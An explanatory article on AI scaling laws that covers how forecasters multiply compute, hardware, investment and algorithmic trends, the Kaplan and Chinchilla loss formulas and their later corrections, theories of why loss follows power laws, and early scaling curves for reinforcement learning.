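# Scaling laws and the compounding of exponential trends in AI progress

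## The compounding claim and the terms it uses

Neural scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict an AI model's error from its size, the amount of data it learns from, and the amount of computation used to train it. These inputs have grown exponentially since about 2010. Some forecasters multiply the growth rates together and argue that AI progress compounds, meaning that several fast trends combine into a much faster one.

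### What training consumes

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and training adjusts them. Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

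Loss is the model's average prediction error on text it did not train on, so lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of one in four gives a loss of about 1.39, one in two gives about 0.69, and certainty gives zero. The average never reaches zero on real text, because the next word is not always predictable.

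Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications in a training run, in units of floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, described two ways to count it in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018). Someone who knows the network's design can take the multiply-and-add steps for one training example, double them (each step is two operations), triple the result to cover the backward pass that works out the corrections, and multiply by the number of examples and of passes through the data. In a standard language model each parameter takes part in about one such step per token, which gives a common rule of thumb:

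training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a hypothetical model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. When a model's design is secret, analysts instead multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the assumed share of peak speed achieved, usually a third. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, the estimates from design and from hardware are both roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

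Forecasters prefer to express totals this large in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude and a threefold increase is about half of one. Multiplying factors together is equivalent to adding their orders of magnitude.

Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Post-training then shapes how the model acts, through methods such as further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. A finished model also uses computation each time it answers a question. This is called test-time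 compute, and developers can increase it by letting the model work through more intermediate steps before it answers.

### Growth over time and response to an input

An exponential trend grows by the same factor in every equal period of time. A power law relates an output to an input rather than to time, and multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. The two are easy to confuse because both can appear as straight lines, the exponential on a chart with one logarithmic axis and the power law on a chart with two.

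In a hypothetical case, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by a fifth. Reducible loss is the part of the loss above the floor that no amount of scaling removes. Developer A multiplies its compute by ten each year, while Developer B adds nine units of compute each year.

| Year | A's compute | A's reducible loss | B's compute | B's reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
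| 1 | 10 | 0.80 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.64 | 19 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.51 | 28 | 0.72 |

The same power law applies to both developers, but only A's compute grows exponentially, so only A's loss keeps falling by a fifth a year. A's first improvement, of 0.20, took nine extra units of compute, and its third, of 0.13, took nine hundred. A scaling law is therefore not enough to make a forecast. The forecaster also has to assume how quickly the input will grow, which depends on budgets, factories and research staff.

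### How the claim developed

If three trends each double every year, their product doubles every four months. The product still grows exponentially, and its growth rate does not increase unless at least one of the trends speeds up.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis named three drivers of AI progress (algorithms, data and compute) but tracked only compute, the easiest to count. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked progress in algorithms by measuring how much training compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet (a standard test of labelled photographs, here with five guesses allowed per picture). By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had.

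In a passage they described as more speculative than the rest of the paper, they multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute by the 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018. The product, 7.5 million, is the growth in what they called effective compute. They defined it by asking how far someone would have had to scale up the models of 2012, with more compute, parameters and data and a little tuning but no new ideas, to match the capabilities of 2018. A companion post, OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency*, compares measuring compute this way to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012.

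The factor of 25 comes from image classifiers, while the factor of 300,000 comes from much larger systems such as AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. Hernandez and Brown knew this and thought 25 was probably too low, because machine translation had shown a 61-fold gain in three years and their method could not measure the progress needed to achieve something for the first time. They declined to forecast whether any of the trends would continue.

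A post on the forum LessWrong the same year, *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* (2020), did make the forecast. Its author would not simply extend the compute trend, because without better hardware that implied a single training run costing between $100 billion and $1 trillion by 2025. The post starts instead from what a company might plausibly pay in 2030, $1 billion to $10 billion:

- training budgets grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold over the decade;
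- hardware improves 8- to 13-fold;
- algorithms improve 100- to 1,000-fold.

The product ranges from 800,000 to 130 million, a factor of about 160, because the errors multiply along with the gains. To put this range in context, the author cited the writer Gwern's very rough estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 would need 2.2 million times more compute to predict text as well as a person. That estimate uses a power law to extend GPT-3's performance curve far beyond any measurement. Readers objected that speed-ups on a task already solved are a poor guide to unsolved ones. The author later added a note expressing lower confidence in algorithmic progress.

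Leopold Aschenbrenner restated the claim in orders of magnitude in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a system that can do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. He estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. On his estimates, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5. At half an order a year each, the two trends would give only 4 orders in four years. He thought it very likely that compute would grow by 2 orders in that time, but his best guess requires nearly 3, which he called plausible.

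Aschenbrenner also described a third source of progress, which he called "unhobbling". It includes post-training, step-by-step reasoning, access to tools and other changes that make an existing model more useful. He judged that its effect was roughly similar in size to the others, but left it out of the sum because he had no good way to express it in units of compute.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind made the most explicit version of the claim in June 2026, in *From AGI to ASI* (artificial superintelligence). They multiplied three annual factors: 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. They rounded the product, 11.25, down to tenfold a year. Ten years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They called the figure conservative and warned that uncertainty about each factor compounds too. The algorithms factor matters most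 here. Hernandez and Brown's measurement implies a factor of only about 1.7 a year, which would lower the product to about 6, while a sixfold estimate that Genewein and colleagues also cite would raise it above 22.

### Which trends contain which

All four versions fit one identity:

effective compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar × software gain

Operations per dollar are the price-performance of hardware. The first two terms together make up training compute, so a forecast can use either investment and price-performance or compute, but using all three counts the same growth twice. The DeepMind factors for investment and price-performance multiply to 3.75 (1.5 times 2.5), close to the fourfold annual growth in training compute that the same researchers report. If someone treated compute, investment, hardware and algorithms as four separate trends, the product would be 45 a year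 instead of 11, an overstatement of about a thousandfold after five years.

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI* avoids the mistake by using budgets and hardware and leaving compute out. Hernandez and Brown avoided it by starting with the growth in compute and then splitting it into Moore's law (the historical doubling of computing power per dollar every two years) and a remainder for money and parallel computing. Moore's law gives a factor of eight over six years, so the remainder accounts for nearly all of the 300,000-fold increase in compute.

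Falling prices pose the same problem. Hernandez and Brown mention a contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The operations needed for that accuracy had fallen only tenfold. The dollar figure also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip, so multiplying it by a hardware trend would count the hardware gains twice. Data can be double-counted too. Under the 2020 definition, scaling up a model already includes giving it the extra data that a larger model requires, so growth in the quantity of data is not a separate factor. Improvements in data quality can be counted as part of the software gain.

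### Trends that lean on one another

The identity correctly accounts for past progress, but it does not make the terms independent. A forecaster who assumes that one term stops growing cannot assume that the others will continue growing as before.

Spending depends on algorithms. A researcher with a fixed deadline is limited by how many chips the budget allows and by how many can usefully work on one problem, and the second limit is scientific. According to OpenAI's 2018 account, diminishing returns from spreading data across many chips restricted the value of larger runs between 2014 and 2016, until new training methods and specialised hardware raised the limit. Some of the growth that appears to come from money therefore came from better technique.

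Algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because researchers need compute to run experiments. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, a forum post that splits effective compute into hardware and efficiency, warns that the shares are not causal contributions, since the efficiency gains might never have come without the extra compute. More efficient training, in turn, lets researchers run more experiments in the same time and budget. Investment supports both. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown thought the rise in AI investment was probably important for keeping algorithmic progress at the pace they measured.

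Genewein and colleagues argue that even a reader who doubts that investment can keep growing should expect hardware and algorithms to cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. This estimate assumes that algorithms keep contributing a factor of three a year even as investment levels off. If research needs growing budgets to stay on its trend, that factor would fall, and fourfold would be too high.

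The strength of the compounding claim depends on whether the trends multiply cleanly and whether they can last. Hernandez and Brown state that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, but the product is exact only if a software gain measured on one task and at one scale carries over to others, and they left open how far theirs would carry over to other tasks. The trends may also slow. If investment were flat and the other two DeepMind factors were unchanged, growth would drop from 11.25 times a year to 4.5 times, and each order of magnitude would take about eighteen months instead of a little under twelve. Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration all plausible before 2030. Aschenbrenner is confident about 2027 but expects a "slow slog" after the early 2030s, once spending has neared the limit of what an economy can support, chips are fully specialised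 for AI and most of the suitable researchers already work in the field.

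## How loss falls with model size, data and compute

Researchers derive scaling laws by training many networks that differ mainly in scale, plotting the error of each, and fitting a curve. Three studies, from 2017, 2020 and 2022, produced the curves that forecasters use. All three found that error falls as a power law of scale, but the second and third recommended very different ways to allocate a computing budget. The third also contained a curve-fitting mistake that went uncorrected for two years.

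### The first learning curves

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how error falls as the training set grows. They took datasets from four fields and divided each into subsets, each about twice the size of the last, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For each subset, they searched for the model size that did best on held-out examples. The work used roughly 50 years of processor time.

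Theory at the time mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, so that quadrupling the data would at least halve the error. The measured exponents were much smaller. The last column below is calculated from the exponents and ignores any floor on the error.

| Task | Exponent | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 39,000-fold |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 1,600-fold |
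| Translation | 0.128 | 220-fold |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10-fold |
| Image classification (first guess) | 0.309 | 9-fold |

The top figure lies far beyond the range the team measured, but it shows how slowly language models improve with data alone.

The exponent depended on the task and very little on the network's design. Two different designs for predicting words gave almost exactly the same exponent, and changing the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) lowered the error curve for predicting characters by about 5% without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent for a given task. They also explained that a model with very little data can only guess, and that with enough data its error should settle at a floor set by mislabelled examples and by whatever is unpredictable. They had reached that floor only on toy problems.

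### Power laws for transformers

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, ran the experiment on transformers, the network design behind current language models. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They fitted one law for each input, to be used when that input alone limits performance:

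- model size: L = (N_c / N)^0.076
- data: L = (D_c / D)^0.095
- compute: L = (C_c / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and C the training compute. The subscripted constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and multiplying compute by ten lowers it by about 11% if the compute is allocated optimally. The shape of the network hardly mattered. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with the parameter count fixed, the loss changed by a few percent at most.

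"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also estimated how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and data. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, so with ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.4 times larger but train on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Large models learn more from each token, and it is more efficient to stop training them early, when the loss is still about 10% above its eventual value. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Nvidia and Microsoft's MT-NLG had 530 billion, but both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

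None of the three formulas levels off at a loss above zero, so all of them must fail at some scale. Under Kaplan and colleagues' allocation of compute, data grows so slowly that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than is possible under the data law. They estimated that the two curves cross near 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a trillion parameters, at a loss of about 1.7, though the scale could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. By 2021, Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

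### The Chinchilla formula

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) revisited how to split compute between model size and training data. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways.

In the first, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked out the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Plotting loss against size for one budget gives a valley, because a model that is too small runs out of capacity and one that is too large sees too little text. The bottom of the valley is the best size. The third method fitted a single formula to all the runs:

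L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which corresponds to the entropy of the text, the uncertainty about the next token that remains however good the model is. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, even with perfect training. The third is the loss added by learning from only D tokens, in a limited number of steps. These two terms make up the reducible loss.

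All three methods implied that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46, so with ten times the compute, parameters and training tokens should each roughly triple. On that basis, Gopher was about four times too large for the compute used to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by using the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a standard text collection, and did better on most benchmark tasks.

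The paper acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages. It also used a better optimiser, which improved results on its own in a smaller trial. The comparison included only two large runs. But the direction of the result has held up, as other developers who re-estimated how to allocate compute have also found that model size and training data should grow roughly in proportion.

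### What the replication corrected

The third method gave slightly different results from the other two. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tried to repeat it in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. They then set aside five outliers and refitted the formula.

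| Constants | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The original constants implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The new constants give about 20, which matches the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla and the results of their other two methods. The original search for the best constants stopped too early because the program averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made further improvements look negligible. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this.

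The same fault explains the paper's narrow confidence interval for the exponent on model size, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. The paper also introduced error by rounding β from 0.2849, the value in the source file, to 0.28, which inflates the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens.

The corrected constants support the practical advice, but they also raise the estimate of the loss that scaling cannot remove. At Chinchilla's size and data, the reducible loss is 0.23 with the original constants and 0.16 with the new ones, so further scaling can improve the model by almost a third less than it first appeared. The new constants are not exact either. The standard error on B is 1,293, more than half its value, and Besiroglu and colleagues set aside runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which the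 formula fits badly.

### Working out the best split

The formula makes it possible to calculate the best use of any budget. Training compute is about 6ND, so once a developer has a budget C and picks a model size N, the data follows: D = C / 6N. Substituting this into the formula gives

L = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and swells the third. The loss is lowest where the two effects balance, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

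α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

If α and β were equal, the two penalties would be equal as well. Solving for N and D gives

- N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))
- D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))
- where G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β))

With the corrected constants, G is about 0.12. The exponents are 0.51 for model size and 0.49 for data, so both quantities grow roughly as the square root of compute.

Gopher's budget was 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, and one sixth of that is 9.6 × 10²². Raising this to the power 0.513 and multiplying by G gives about 72 billion parameters. Dividing 9.6 × 10²² by 72 billion gives 1.33 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter. Both the parameter count and the token count are very close to Chinchilla's. The table compares this model with a much smaller and a much larger one on the same budget.

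| Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 4.8 trillion | 0.126 | 0.048 | 1.991 |
| 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.081 | 0.077 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 343 billion | 0.050 | 0.126 | 1.993 |

Loss rises slowly as model size moves away from the optimum. A model almost four times too small has a loss only 0.017 higher, and it is far cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users often deliberately train small models on much more text than the rule suggests.

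When N and D are chosen optimally, the reducible loss is proportional to C^-0.178, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of it. The total loss falls much less because most of it is irreducible. Using ten times Gopher's compute would lower the total from 1.974 to about 1.92, a drop of under 3%.

Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 is compatible with 0.178 because it describes the total loss, while 0.178 describes only the part above the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies report about 0.05 when they fit a power law without a floor. Leaving out the floor leads to a "dramatic underestimation" of the exponents, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the total loss also falls with an exponent of about 0.05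 around 10²⁰ FLOP, but the exponent drops to 0.014 by Gopher's budget. If the floor is about where Besiroglu and colleagues put it, extending a straight line through small runs will therefore overestimate how well large ones perform.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The gap between C^0.73 and C^0.50 widens with scale. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the model grows about 155 times larger under the first rule and about 32 times larger under the second. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between the rules to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers normally lower it gradually during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, regardless of the run's length.

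This turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the Kaplan result and then removed the differences one at a time. They used over 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. The numbers are the exponents on model size. (The 2020 paper had a raw exponent of 0.88, which became 0.73 after a correction for batch size, the amount of text processed per step.)

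| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute used by the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This omission is small for a large model, but it understated the compute for the smallest models in the study by about 90%. The study's warmup, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, so the small models had to train on more text than was worthwhile just to complete it. The batches were also too large for small models, which left time for only a few hundred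 steps. Fixing the learning-rate decay, the cause that Hoffmann and colleagues suspected, changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the last row reaches the Chinchilla value with no decay.

These faults all distorted small training runs the most. The exponent is the slope of the fitted line, so errors at one end change it. Porian and colleagues found that their fixes to warmup, batch size and learning rate lowered the loss substantially in small runs and barely at all in larger ones. A scaling law can therefore fit its own data almost perfectly and still have the wrong slope. The reproduced Kaplan lines had an R² of 0.998 or better.

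### How far the fits extrapolate

A good fit is therefore weak evidence, and the better test is to predict the result of a run that has not finished. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-4. Its researchers fitted a power law with a floor to runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's run began, and without looking at its partial results, they predicted its final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate. This is the longest extrapolation of the tests here, but it is one run, described by the company that made it, and OpenAI had specifically developed training methods that behave predictably across scales. Chinchilla was an extrapolation too, since the largest budget in the second method was about 190 times smaller than Gopher's. But the published test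 was whether one model would beat another, which is easier to pass than predicting a specific loss.

The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies it to a model trained on a billion particle jets, the sprays of debris from high-energy collisions. The fit used runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The five larger models trained afterwards all came within 0.66% of their predicted loss, with an average error of 0.26%.

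Other recent work finds weaknesses in the Chinchilla formula itself. The formula adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited data, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is large or small. The joint formula of Kaplan and colleagues couples the two, so a larger model gains more from extra data. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla form with one that keeps its exponents and adds such a coupling. On one public grid of training runs, the Chinchilla form's error was about three times larger far outside the fitted range than inside it (2.46 against 0.77), and the coupled form did only slightly better there, at 2.32. When the fit used only an L-shaped selection of the runs, the errors far outside the range were 9.82 for the Chinchilla form and 1.57 for the coupled form. So the choice of formula matters most when there are few runs to fit, as is usual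 when people use a scaling law to save money.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* finds that the two-variable Chinchilla formula generally fits worse than standard machine-learning methods and has no theoretical basis. It recommends predicting the loss with a small neural network instead. Such a network may interpolate better, but it provides no exponent for extrapolating beyond the data. The paper does support the power law in one variable. For models of fixed size, exponential curves in the amount of data had about 24 times the squared error of power laws.

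Researchers also disagree about how small the experiments can be. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an earlier survey that found laws built from small models unreliable, but concludes that with rigorous tuning, scaling laws appear even at a few million parameters, though extrapolating from them requires care. This fits what Porian and colleagues found.

Some loss curves don't follow a single power law. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) describes work on "broken" scaling laws, in which a curve passes from one power law to another. Kaplan and colleagues saw a mild case in their data, with a visible lump where the best network changed from one layer to two. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw curvature. Fits to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their compute range gave different lines, and the trend suggested that even smaller models might be best at very large compute budgets.

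Loss can drift above a power law because of poor tuning, even when no limit is near. When this happened to the language models in the 2017 study on the larger datasets, Hestness and colleagues usually recovered much of the gap by raising the batch size and learning rate. An analyst cannot distinguish poor tuning from a real limit by looking only at the final losses.

### Why the loss follows a power law

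Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theoretical understanding of their laws, and that this made it difficult to know when to trust them. Several explanations have appeared since, each tying the exponent to another measurable quantity.

The oldest explanation for the power law concerns the dimension of the data. A photograph has millions of pixels, but realistic photographs vary in a much smaller number of independent ways, d. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats a network as fitting a function over this d-dimensional space. N parameters divide the space into roughly N patches, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits each patch with a flat piece, the squared error shrinks as the fourth power of the width. Loss then falls as about N^(−4/d), so it falls more slowly with model size when the data has more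 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks whose dimension they could set, and the prediction held.

The test is harder to interpret for real text. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 would imply about 53 dimensions, and the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 would imply between 11 and 12. Most of that difference comes from whether the fit includes a floor on the loss.

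*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes another explanation, in which a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, called quanta, and the network learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+s). A model that has learned the first n skills still has higher loss wherever a rarer one is needed, and the combined frequency of those rarer skills falls roughly as 1/n^s. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, the loss follows a power law in N with exponent s, even though each skill is learned all at once.

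Michaud and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data. They then used a language model's gradients (the corrections that each example would make to the weights) to sort its predictions into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed a power law with the right exponent. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points to related evidence that splitting the loss by groups of examples reveals sudden improvements that the average hides. This supports the idea that learning is discrete, but it is weak evidence about the order in which skills are learned.

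*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the account usually treats skills as independent, when many build on others. How fast the loss falls also depends on when the network learns each skill. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) works out two cases for skills whose frequencies fall as 1/k^α. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss falls as a power law in training steps with an exponent of (α − 1)/α, or 0.33 when α is 1.5. If the network learns skills one after another at a steady pace, the exponent is α − 1, or 0.5 for the same α.

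The superposition account explains the fall in loss by how a network represents features of text. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. Text has many more useful features than the list has entries, so the model can represent them all only if they overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied a toy model of this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. When the model represents only the most common features cleanly, the exponent depends on how often features occur, much as in the skills account. When it represents all of them with overlap, both the interference between features and the loss are inversely proportional to width for a wide range of feature frequencies. The paper reports that four families of open models show this strong overlap and match the prediction.

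The Chinchilla exponent is also consistent with loss being proportional to 1/width. A transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so if depth grows in proportion to width, the parameter count N grows as width³ and the loss falls as N^(−1/3). The corrected Chinchilla exponent, α, is 0.348, with a standard error of 0.02.

That match is weak evidence, because a data manifold with 12 dimensions also gives an exponent of one third. The accounts differ more in what should change the exponent. If the structure of the data determines the exponent, it should vary with the data but not with the network. Hestness and colleagues saw this pattern, with exponents that differed almost fivefold between tasks and hardly at all between network designs. But they measured the exponent for data, while superposition concerns the exponent for model size, which it predicts should be nearly the same for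 many kinds of data. Kaplan and colleagues did find nearly identical size exponents on books, Wikipedia and other text, but they had trained all the models on a single dataset, so the finding doesn't show which account is right. A much better test would be to train one family of models on several datasets with very different statistics and fit α with a loss floor each time.

The two kinds of account may also both be right, since the Chinchilla formula has one term for each. On the data side, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) makes the most precise prediction so far. It measures how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer (exponent γ) and how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance (exponent β, unrelated to the β in the Chinchilla formula). From these it predicts a data exponent of γ/2β, with no free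 parameters. The paper reports that this prediction matches the learning curves of transformers trained from scratch, including on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. This result deserves more weight than the others because the theory predicts the exponent in advance instead of explaining a known one afterwards, though these stories are much simpler than the text that large models train on.

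### What a loss curve leaves out

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are either easy or unpredictable for any model. Suppose an improvement lowers the average by 0.01, which is barely visible on a chart. If the whole improvement comes from one token in a hundred, the model now gives the correct answer on those tokens 2.7 times its previous probability. If those tokens decide whether a proof or a program is correct, a tiny change in loss comes with a large change in what the model can do. Kaplan and colleagues warned of this in 2020 and compared it to economic growth, whose smooth total doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

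Predicting performance on tasks from the loss has been much harder than predicting the loss itself. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives one reason, which is that smaller models all perform alike on some tasks, leaving no trend to extrapolate. The shape of the curve also varies widely between tasks. There are theoretical grounds for expecting some connection between loss and task performance. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* describes a framework by Arora and Goyal in which a lower loss implies improvement in individual skills and in combinations of them. A result of that kind shows that skills improve as loss falls, but a forecaster also needs to know which skills will improve and when.

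Losses are comparable between models only if the test text and the vocabulary are the same, because a model that splits text into longer tokens makes fewer, harder predictions. Kaplan's crossing point at a loss of 1.7 and Hoffmann's original floor of 1.69 come from different text and different tokens, so their closeness doesn't show agreement about the entropy of language.

Each run in the Chinchilla study made less than one full pass over its data, so the data term describes fresh text and cannot be assumed to hold for repeated text. The constants are also specific to the study's training recipe, text mixture and range of sizes. They apply only to pretraining, and the returns to reinforcement learning must be fitted separately.

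## Returns to reinforcement learning and test-time compute

The Chinchilla formula describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have also put large amounts of computation into reinforcement learning and into letting a finished model work longer on each answer. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, combined the two. Researchers have fitted curves to both, though over much narrower ranges than for pretraining, and they disagree about how far developers can scale these methods before they become too expensive.

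### Learning from answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. In mathematics and programming, a computer can score an attempt with little computation, by comparing the model's final answer with a known solution or by running its code against tests. Under GRPO, a common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, often 16. A correct attempt scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0. The training procedure subtracts the group's average from each score, then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

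If 4 attempts out of 16 succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt counts for zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A problem is useful only while the model solves it on some attempts and fails on others, so the model learns less and less from a fixed set of problems as it improves.

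Reinforcement learning also provides sparse feedback. A solution thousands of tokens long receives a single score, whereas pretraining provides feedback on every token. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), estimates that reinforcement learning receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of training compute as next-token prediction.

### How predictable the training curves are

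Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) on finding out whether early training predicts later training. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. This curve was chosen over a power law because it gave more stable fits.

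One set of fits put B at about 2 for the best recipe. At that value, a run achieves 1% of its eventual gain by a tenth of C_mid, half by C_mid, 90% by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid. Nearly all the improvement therefore happens within two orders of magnitude of compute, and the value of further compute depends on the ceiling.

For the main test, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 others. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000, and the pass rate stayed close to the forecast. A larger model, Llama-4 Scout, also followed the curve fitted to its first 16,000 GPU-hours when they trained it to 45,000.

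These are extrapolations by factors of 2 and 2.8, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pretraining loss from runs at least 10,000 times smaller. They are also easier if a run is already far past its midpoint, because the pass rate can then change only a little.

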